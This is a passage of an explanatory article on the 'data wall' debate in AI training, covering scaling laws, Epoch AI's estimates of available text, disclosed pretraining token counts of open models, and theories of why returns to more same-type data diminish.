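# The data wall in AI training: diminishing returns to one kind of data, and where recent gains came from

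## The claim that there is no data wall

A data wall is the point at which a shortage of usable human text stops language models from improving. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Developers have made them more capable partly by training them on more writing, most of it from the internet, but the amount people have written is limited. Since about 2024, researchers and commentators have argued over whether the supply is running out and how much that would matter.

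Some people deny that there is a data wall. They argue that developers have already trained models on so much ordinary web text that more would add little, and that the striking gains of recent years came mostly from elsewhere. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how developers train models and what they expect more text to do.

### How developers train a language model

A model reads text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual token. Text suits this method unusually well because nobody has to write out the answers. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that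 one passage can also serve as many training examples, since the developer can cut it off at different places and have the model predict what comes next. Robot makers have no comparable store of examples, so data is a problem for them from the start.

Developers grade the result by its loss, the average error in predicting text they kept out of training. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, uses the term log-perplexity for the same quantity. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in capability. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the far more capable GPT-4 about 0.91.

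Pretraining takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program computes the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

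Pretraining alone produces a model that can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and they reward success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. He adds that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A model can therefore become much more capable without any change in its pretraining loss.

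### What the scaling law predicts

When researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A formula that fits such a curve is a scaling law, and the usual form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their results. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from having too small a model, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, increases. B/D^β is the part that comes from training on too little text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens, D, increases. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because the writing itself is unpredictable and no reader can always guess the next word. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know the value of E for its own test text.

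In published fits, β is around 0.3, so the data term halves each time the amount of text grows tenfold. If the text runs out at some amount D_max, a bigger model still lowers the loss for a while, as A/N^α heads towards zero, but the loss can never fall below E + B/D_max^β. This floor is the closest the formula comes to a data wall, but it is a limit on loss for one body of text, which is quite different from a limit on what models can do. The formula also assumes that every token is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, so it does not account for repeated text or a switch to another kind of data.

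The worry about supply comes from applying the formula to growing budgets. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind worked out how to divide compute between model size and text, a result known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises the rule as doubling both the model and the data for every fourfold increase in compute. The researchers had tested it only up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, extended the reasoning to a run of 7 × 10^27 operations, about what half a million of Nvidia's B200 chips could do in six months. At 60 tokens per parameter, that run would need 260 trillion tokens. The right ratio at such scales is uncertain, perhaps from 20 to 200, so the run could need anywhere from roughly 150 trillion to 480 trillion tokens. The worry is reasonable,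 because the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the whole stock of good, accessible text was around 300 trillion tokens.

### Three steps, and the gap between them

The case against a data wall breaks down like this:

1. Returns to more same-type data diminish.
2. Recent gains did not come mainly from more internet data.
3. So there is no data wall.

Diminishing returns are real, but on their own they prove very little. Under the scaling law, they begin with the first token, and they were present for GPT-3 in 2020, when adding text and compute was working very well. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the essayist Gwern's website, proposes reserving the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict, which would exclude the ordinary flattening of the curve.

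A developer approaching a limit would also see diminishing returns. Each new batch of text would help less than the one before, until no further batch was worth its cost or none existed. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* starts from the same premise as the people who deny the wall but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that progress towards very general AI may be slower than its proponents expect. The writer allows that other methods might get past the wall. Since the same premise is used to support opposed conclusions, the disagreement must depend on some other assumption.

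The claim that there is no data wall assumes that other inputs can keep raising capability once the supply of text stops growing. If models recently improved a great deal while the web text they trained on hardly changed, then substitutes for that text exist, but this doesn't show that they will last. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning and similar techniques as ways to elicit a pretrained model's latent abilities. If that is right, and pretraining stalls for lack of text, later stages of training could have less and less to elicit.

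The second step also shows less than it may seem to, because gains that did not come from more internet data may still have come from other changes in the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that the newer datasets saved more compute than the newer designs. The datasets had become both much larger and better filtered, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. It does rule out any version of the claim in which data hardly mattered.

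Much of the disagreement over the data wall comes from writers who switch between two meanings of "wall". Diminishing returns are nearly enough to show that a wall exists if the word means a marked slowdown, but almost any working substitute for the scarce data refutes the claim if it means a complete stop. The second meaning is better, because a slowdown that other inputs offset has different consequences from a shortage that stops improvement.

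### What "more of the same" means

"Same-type data" covers two things that behave differently: repeated tokens that the model has already seen, and new text from the same distribution, such as uncollected web pages that resemble those in the training set.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion unique tokens for four full passes, or epochs. The model processes 40 trillion tokens, but the number of unique tokens, U, is still 10 trillion. If all the text were fresh, U would also be 40 trillion. The difference matters because language has a long tail of facts, idioms and turns of reasoning that each appear very rarely, perhaps once in a hundred billion tokens. Additional ordinary web text contains more examples of these rarities even if no page in it has a new idea, whereas repeated text contains only examples the model has already seen. Repeats do help up to a point; *Musings on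 Text Data Wall* puts about five passes on a par with five times as much unique text.

"There is plenty of data left" can mean that models can train on the same data repeatedly, or that many pages have not yet been collected. The first claim needs evidence that models keep learning from repeated data, while the second needs evidence that the uncollected pages exist and are worth training on.

A finer division comes from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley and separates three kinds of shortage:

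- **Quantity:** too little data from a distribution that the developer already has samples of. More Wikipedia articles would help.
- **Quality:** data that teaches the right skills but demonstrates them poorly. Step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would simply filtering out bad text.
- **Coverage:** no data at all on some skill or body of knowledge. Forethought's example is a training set full of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them.

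Diminishing returns to data of the same type concern only quantity, so better or different data might still help. A person can believe both that extra web text is nearly worthless and that a lack of good data severely limits models. Forethought's scheme also counts extra RL coding tasks at the same level of difficulty as more quantity, so an argument that adding similar web pages brings diminishing returns raises the same question about adding similar coding tasks.

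### How the argument developed

Forecasts of a data shortage came before the phrase "data wall". An early one, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, gave about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The figure came from a poll of some of Epoch's staff, so it is only informed opinion. Epoch AI's later *Will we run out of data?* noted that chips had so far been the main constraint on developers and asked whether the finite supply of human text could become the main constraint instead.

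The term "data wall" was in common use by mid-2024. In *The Data Wall is Important*, a LessWrong post of 10 June, JustisMills (2024) argued that the best models had already been trained on nearly all the high-quality text available, and that forecasters who extrapolated the trend were ignoring an input about to run out. AI companies sounded confident, but JustisMills argued that they would have done so whether they had nearly solved the problem or merely needed to reassure investors, and concluded that rumours could not settle which was true.

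Commenters under the post disputed the premise. One argued that there was literally no wall, because developers can repeat data, and that money and chips would run out first. Another pointed out that Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages that most people mean by training on "the internet", holds only part of the web, and guessed that developers could find about ten times as much. JustisMills found this helpful but replied that at the pace developers were scaling up, a factor of ten still left the wall quite close. As in the wider dispute, the objections rest on different meanings of "more data". The first fails if repeated data soon stops helping, and the second fails if the uncollected pages are mostly junk.

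Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* accepted that no large areas of the textual web remained uncollected, but argued that the shortage would constrain open projects and not rich companies such as OpenAI and Google. Part of its evidence was record spending on data centres, but that spending shows only what executives believed, and they may have been wrong.

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most closely associated with the idea that scale brings intelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that pretraining as then practised would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* treated the Reuters remark as a major concession, but cautioned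 that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals and stood to benefit if scale alone stopped being an advantage. The newsletter also relayed reports that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved less than the company hoped, and that staff partly blamed a lack of high-quality data.

But a model can disappoint for reasons other than a shortage of data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, explained the pause in pretraining growth without citing data. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, and that a run on the scale of earlier generational jumps would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Overall progress also continued. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration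 in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, half a year before the headlines about a plateau, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. So in the strict sense of the term, nobody had hit a data wall in 2024.

Forethought takes a position between the two camps. It says that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. This is plausible, and it fits both the complaints from inside the companies and the continued gains. But Forethought mentions it only as an analogy in an essay about later stages of AI, and does not estimate the size of the slowdown.

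### Three readings of the same progress

These positions rest on three accounts of what internet text contributed. *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* (2024) clearly takes the view that internet data drove the gains. It says that decades of accumulated data and better graphics chips made rapid progress possible, and that developers have used both up. Those who deny the wall hold that internet data did not drive the recent gains. Forethought gives the third account, much as *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore* did earlier, that companies had nearly all the web text there was, so they began to buy and create other data.

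The accounts lead to different expectations.

| Reading | Token counts | Swaps of data type | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet data drove the gains | Capability rises with unique web tokens and stalls when they stop growing | Replacing web text with other data, token for token, gains little | Falls while web text grows, then flattens, and capability flattens with it |
| Internet data did not drive the gains | Capability rises even while unique web tokens stay flat and usable text lies unused | A change of quality or coverage gains far more than extra web text | Either stays flat while capability rises, or falls through better methods on the same text |
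| Internet data ran short and other inputs made up for it | Use of web text nears the available stock, and repeats and other data grow | Substitutes gain a good deal, but fresh web text would still have helped | Falls more slowly than before for a time, while RL and other inputs lift capability |

The readings may be correct for different years. Web text could easily have driven the gains up to GPT-4 and contributed little to later ones, so a claim about "recent" progress needs to include dates.

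Rapid gains at a nearly constant loss would be strong evidence against the view that everything depended on internet text. They would be much weaker evidence about whether companies no longer need web text or cannot get any more of it, because in either case companies would turn to RL and pay experts to write training material. Token counts can help distinguish these two explanations, since a developer that leaves good text unused is not short of it. Settling the question would also require comparing the model a company trained with the one it would have had with another ten trillion fresh tokens of good web text, and companies rarely publish that comparison.

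## How much text exists and how much is used

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt to compare how much good text exists with how much goes into a training run. Its estimate of the supply, 300 trillion tokens, is easy to misuse because it already includes an allowance for repeated text.

### Estimating the stock

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so the researchers used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated its size from search results. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text, and checked how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and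 a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page also reports roughly half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used, so the method is rough.

Common Crawl supplied the amount of plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The raw stock, S, is then:

S = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte

The central values of the inputs give about 440 trillion tokens for the indexed web. Epoch AI ran a simulation that varied each input over its range and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including pages behind logins that search engines cannot reach, holds perhaps 3,100 trillion. Epoch AI calculated the whole-web figure separately, by estimating how much text internet users upload each year and adding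 up the years.

Much of this text is no use for training. RefinedWeb outperformed hand-picked collections after a filtering step removed around 30% of its web text, while another team got its best results by keeping about a tenth of the original Common Crawl text. Epoch AI judged from these results that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. This is the least certain number in the calculation, because there is no accepted measure of quality and a developer who wants a model to know obscure things might reasonably keep more.

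The last step adjusts for repetition. Earlier experiments suggested that training on the same text many times could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the unique data. Epoch AI lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more passes than anyone uses in practice. For example, if 20% of 510 trillion tokens are usable and repetition triples their value, the effective stock is about 306 trillion tokens. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

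The 300 trillion figure counts the tokens a model could usefully process, including repeats. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI puts the allowance for repetition at a factor of two to five, which leaves 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens. Responding to the forecast by proposing four epochs over 300 trillion tokens therefore counts the repeats twice. The 260-trillion-token run projected in *Musings on Text Data Wall* would also need several passes over most of the good text on the indexed web.

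The estimate has changed greatly before. In 2022 Epoch AI put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could learn from several passes over the same text, which raised it again. The forecast date became four years later, although the web had hardly changed. Another revision of what counts as usable could move the forecast just as far in either direction.

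### When demand catches up

Epoch AI first projected demand by extending the historical trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would pass a quadrillion tokens around the end of the decade. But computing budgets limit how much text developers can process, so Epoch AI also made a projection based on expected budgets.

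The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter means that N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and so:

D = √(20C/6)

By this formula, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 is estimated to have used, would need about 13 trillion tokens. A run a thousand times bigger would need only about 400 trillion.

Epoch AI's final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. Its median estimate for when a single training run will use a dataset as large as the whole effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

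These dates assume that developers train models to get the most capability from a given amount of training compute. But smaller models cost less to run, so a company with many users may train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. With compute held fixed, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters k-fold raises the number of tokens by a factor of √k. Fivefold overtraining needs about 2.2 times as much text and would bring full use forward to 2027, while hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much and would have brought it forward to 2025.

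Meta had already gone that far with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It trained that model using 15 trillion tokens, at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and trained the 70-billion-parameter version at about 10 times the ratio. The 2025 date was based on the assumption that developers would train their largest models the same way, which costs much more. No disclosed run has come close to 300 trillion tokens.

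### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish the number of tokens in their training data but little else about it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 openly available releases from 17 model families. Thirty-seven releases met their standard for disclosing the size of the pretraining data, but only three met it for the breakdown by subject and two for the breakdown by language. DeepSeek's first models met 6 of the audit's 24 criteria, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 3.

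The totals in the table come from the developers' own documentation. Recent examples include *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) are from South Korea. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi, is from a university in Abu Dhabi.

| Year | Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Notes |
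|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 1 | 1.4 | Largest versions |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 2 | |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 | |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 | |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40 | Includes images and video |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 | Partly synthetic |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 | |
| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 23 | |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 15 more | Text and images, on top of Kimi K2 |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 | |
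| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 32 for the smaller Flash |
| 2026 | Solar Open 2 | 12 | Includes 1 from a second, stricter filtering of the same corpus |
| 2026 | A.X K2 | 8.2 | |
| 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 | About 70% from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon | 22 | About 10 synthetic; the largest model used 15.1 |

The totals are not exactly comparable, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes its developers tried. Totals also vary widely among models from the same year. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3, a fully open model from 2025, at 5.9 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the total for Llama 4 Scout.

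Even so, growth in training data has slowed a good deal and may have stopped, at least among models with published token counts. If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, used well over 24 trillion in 2025, but every 2026 total in the table is below 40 trillion. Parameter counts, however, have kept growing. Kimi announced Kimi K3 in 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.

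Some of the remaining growth comes from other kinds of data. Synthetic text makes up nearly half of the 22 trillion tokens in *K2-Horizon*, and images account for some of the additional tokens in Kimi K2.5. It is harder to tell how much text developers repeat, since few publish the number of unique tokens. The Solar Open 2 team chose to repeat text. After 10 trillion tokens of general training, it filtered the same corpus more strictly and trained on what was left for another trillion. DeepSeek has been more wary of machine-written text and filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk. It did this to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which training on the output of models degrades later ones. Those pages were junk that happened to be on the web, unlike the synthetic text that the K2-Horizon team designed for training.

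A shortage of text is one possible reason for the slowdown. At a usable share of 10–40%, Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens yield 13 to 52 trillion good ones, and most of the totals since 2024 fall in that range. A developer that relies on Common Crawl might therefore have nearly run out of good text, even though plenty remains elsewhere on the web. But some developers had text to spare. The A.X K2 team planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens and stopped after 6.4 trillion, and the K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on about two-thirds as many tokens as its mid-sized ones. Limited compute or time seems a more likely explanation for both.

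Closed developers rarely disclose the size of their training datasets. OpenAI did not report it for GPT-4 or for o1, its first reasoning model, and Google did not report it for Gemini Ultra. Outsiders can estimate dataset sizes from training compute, but only by assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations. That would imply at most about 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or about 40 trillion at five times that ratio, both far below 300 trillion.

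Epoch AI's window has opened, but no disclosed run has used the full stock. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 11% of the effective stock of 300 trillion, though they could be a fifth to a half of the unique usable text if nearly all of them are unique and human-written. If the largest datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from 33 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. At 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in late 2031. Both dates are inside the window, so the forecast has not failed. But the forecast assumed that the growth trend would continue, and in the public record the trend has not continued since 2025.

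### Text that developers cannot get

Some of the text in these estimates is not available for AI training. Publishers increasingly block AI companies' crawlers with code on their sites or prohibit them in their terms of use. Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues audited three widely used datasets, according to a December 2024 feature in Nature. They found that in the best and most heavily used web sources, the share of tokens under such restrictions rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Newspapers had also begun to sue over the use of their articles. If courts require AI developers to pay, Longpre expects academics to suffer most, since they have the least money.

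If demand were growing 2.4-fold a year, losing a third of the stock would bring forward the date of full use by less than six months. The amount of text lost probably understates the damage, because the blocked pages are among the best on the web. New restrictions don't affect the copies that developers already hold, so they matter most for recent writing such as news.

The shortage is much more severe in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites W3Techs estimates that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, compared with nearly half in English and 5% in Japanese. These shares are uncertain, and a different observatory put English at only about 20% in 2023. If the 1.3% figure is right, the indexed web contains under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which perhaps 1 to 3 trillion would survive filtering.

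Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have started to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare. The plan is for specialised material rather than more ordinary prose, so it addresses gaps in coverage more than a shortage of text.

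Chinese developers have managed well despite the shortage of Chinese text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a score of 93.1% for the larger model on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, though its training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens can hardly be mostly Chinese web pages. The South Korean team behind A.X K2 planned for 73% English text in the first stage of pretraining and 90% in the last. Text in one language evidently substitutes to some extent for text in another, at least for general skills. It is less clear that English pages can replace text containing local facts and idioms that people have written down only in Chinese or Korean.

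### Private text, video and speech

The biggest untapped stores of writing are private. Epoch AI estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. The platform figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The researchers estimated the text on each of four sites and scaled it up by the site's share of web traffic, which gave totals ranging from 140 trillion tokens (based on Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (based on Facebook). The messaging figure may be somewhat low because it is based on 4.5 tokens for an average message of 5.66 words, while the paper's own conversion rate gives about seven.

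Adding all private text to the stock would delay its full use by only about a year and a half, because projected demand grows so fast. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase in the stock would delay it by only around three years. Developers are also unlikely to get all the private text. Several competing companies hold it, much of it is low-quality chat, and training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. Each platform's owner can still use its own share, which may give a company such as Meta an advantage that estimates of public text don't measure.

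Video looks like a larger source, but most of its tokens stand for pictures, and how much a language model gains from pictures is an open question. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Epoch AI estimated that all online video comes to 1,350 trillion tokens, counting each second as about 30 text tokens. Its inputs seem to give a total about three times higher, since ten years of YouTube alone would come to 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion in the paper.

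Transcribed speech is a closer substitute for writing, but there is far less of it. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or roughly two to three tokens a second. Ten years of YouTube uploads would yield 20 to 35 trillion tokens if someone spoke during every second of every video. This is about as much text as DeepSeek used to train one model, and filtering would reduce it. Transcripts could be valuable for the everyday explanation and conversation that people seldom write down, but they would only briefly postpone the full use of available text.

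Developers could also commission or generate new text. Epoch AI calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Generating text with models is much cheaper, and by early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. The supply of synthetic text has no obvious limit, so the main uncertainty is how much a model learns from it.

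### From token counts to capability

Counts like these can be used to estimate when a particular kind of text will run out, but bigger models would still bring some gains after that date, even without better methods or new kinds of data. Epoch AI estimated that, with the dataset held at 300 trillion tokens, those gains would level off at the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in compute with enough data to match.

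A token total by itself reveals little about a model's abilities, as the two DeepSeek-V4 models show. They trained on almost the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but the larger model answered 55% of the questions correctly on a test of factual recall and the smaller one 30%. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, they were only about two points apart. The smaller model also beat its much larger predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, on most of the tests in *DeepSeek-V4*. It had trained on roughly twice as much text, but DeepSeek had also changed the filtering, the architecture and the training algorithm, so the totals don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra text.

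## Theory: why more of the same data adds less

Diminishing returns follow from the data term of the scaling law, B/D^β. It is harder to explain why loss follows such a formula, and the competing explanations have different implications for a developer that runs out of text.

### What a doubling buys

The constants that DeepMind published with Chinchilla in 2022, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, are good enough for an illustration. Doubling the data from 150 billion to 300 billion tokens lowers the data term from 0.305 to 0.251, a fall of about 0.054. Doubling it from 15 trillion to 30 trillion lowers the term from 0.084 to 0.069, a fall of about 0.015. The second doubling adds 100 times as many tokens, so each new token lowers the data term by less than 1/300 as much.

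In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) identified two mistakes in DeepMind's fit. The original paper had rounded β down from 0.2849, which made the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens, and the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the training results from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula, getting B = 2085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the same two doublings lower the loss by about 0.038 and 0.007, so returns diminish faster than the original constants implied. Both sets of constants come from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so any figure for trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

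On both curves, each doubling of the training text removes the same share of the remaining data term, however much text the developer already has. That share is 18% with the original constants and 22% with the corrected ones. Neither curve reaches a point where new text stops helping, so the gains end only when the developer cannot find enough new tokens for another doubling.

By then there may be little loss left to remove. Suppose a developer went from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, and every token was as good as fresh text. The loss would fall by about 0.048 with the original constants or 0.021 with the corrected ones. In both cases, that is less than the drop from doubling 150 billion tokens to 300 billion. An unlimited supply of similar text beyond 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by at most another 0.036 or 0.011.

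### Facts and skills in a long tail

The most common explanation for the power law is that ordinary text contains a long tail of rare facts and skills. A model learns the common ones early, and after that most new text covers what it has already learned.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses the simplest version, in which a learner only memorises. The learner is right about items it has seen before and wrong about all others, so its error rate is the chance that the next item is new. If the data consisted of a limited number of equally common items, the error would fall exponentially. For the error to fall slowly, as a power law, the data must contain an endless supply of rarer and rarer items. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a language occurs about 1/k times as often as the most common one.

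Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to the skills of language models. Suppose that text calls on skill number k, counting from the most common, with probability

p_k = c / k^(1+s)

where c and s are positive constants. Suppose also that each prediction needs one skill, that every missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever text calls on it, and that a model learns a skill after m examples. In D tokens, skill k comes up about D × p_k times. The rarest skill the model learns, number q, is therefore the one for which D × p_q = m, which gives:

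q = (cD/m)^(1/(1+s))

The loss that more data could still remove is proportional to how often text calls on the skills beyond q. Adding up p_k for all those skills gives approximately (c/s) × q^(−s). Substituting the expression for q:

remaining loss ∝ D^(−s/(1+s)), so β = s/(1+s)

If β is 0.28, s must be about 0.39. Each doubling of the data then gives the model 65% more skills but removes only 18% of the remaining loss, because the new skills are rarer than all the earlier ones.

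Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Their networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly once a model reached a certain size, but on most tokens it improved in several stages. That would make sense if most predictions draw on many skills at once, although the derivation assumes that each needs only one.

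The account also matches the measured exponents poorly. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, then the loss should fall as N^(−s), and β should be smaller than α, the exponent for model size. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an α of 0.35, which implies a β of about 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises a related objection. If frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, then s is zero and so is the predicted exponent for model size, yet real models improve with size. The long tail convincingly explains why returns diminish, but this simple version does not reliably predict how fast.

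### Longer context or more training steps

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from a different property of text. Tokens that are far apart have only a weak statistical connection, so a model needs a lot of data to tell that connection from chance. If the connection between tokens x positions apart weakens as x^(−r), and chance fluctuations in a dataset of D tokens are about D^(−1/2), the model can detect connections up to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)). When the model predicts the next token from the previous x tokens, the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as x^(−g). Substituting the longest detectable distance for x gives a data exponent of g/(2r).

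This theory is attractive because r and g can both be measured from the text, leaving nothing to adjust afterwards. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The small models they trained on each dataset came close to these predictions. But those models could only use connections spanning a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the theory holds for models that read 100,000 tokens at once. If it does, the exponent depends on the kind of text, and a developer could get better returns by changing the data.

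Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the training text barely affects the exponent β. Models turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and as their predictions become more confident, each training step corrects them by less. They calculate that this makes the loss fall as one over the cube root of training time for a wide range of data. Better data would still lower B, but β would stay near 1/3. The original and corrected Chinchilla values of β, 0.28 and 0.37, are on either side of 1/3.

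On this view, developers have mistaken a need for more training steps for a need for more text. In a single pass through the data, every step uses new tokens, so nobody can tell whether the added steps or the added tokens lower the loss. Liu and Gore suggest that once a dataset is large and varied enough, a developer might take more steps by reusing it, which would make a shortage of text much less serious. Repetition tests this idea because it adds steps without adding text. The results support it only up to a point. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass was nearly as good as fresh text, but that heavy repetition could make a model worse than a single pass would.

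### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

In the long-tail account, a model learns about 27 times as many new skills when its data doubles from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens as when it doubles from 150 billion to 300 billion, even though the loss falls only about a quarter as much. Loss weights each skill by how often text requires it, which may have little to do with how much people value it. A chemist who uses the model may need graduate chemistry every day, though web pages seldom require it. But many of the rarest things on the web are trivia, so the count of new skills exaggerates the benefit.

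A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task that fails if the model gets any step wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of finishing a task of H steps, where p^H = 0.5. Raising p from 80% to 90% increases H from about 3.1 to 6.6. Raising p from 99% to 99.5%, a much smaller improvement, increases H from about 69 to 138.

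The arithmetic simplifies real tasks, where a model may notice a mistake and fix it, and where one mistake can make the next more likely. A lower loss on web text also doesn't guarantee more reliable steps. Still, the arithmetic shows that more data could matter even after the curve has flattened. Researchers have to test what the models can do to find out how much a further fall in loss helps.

### Repeated data in theory

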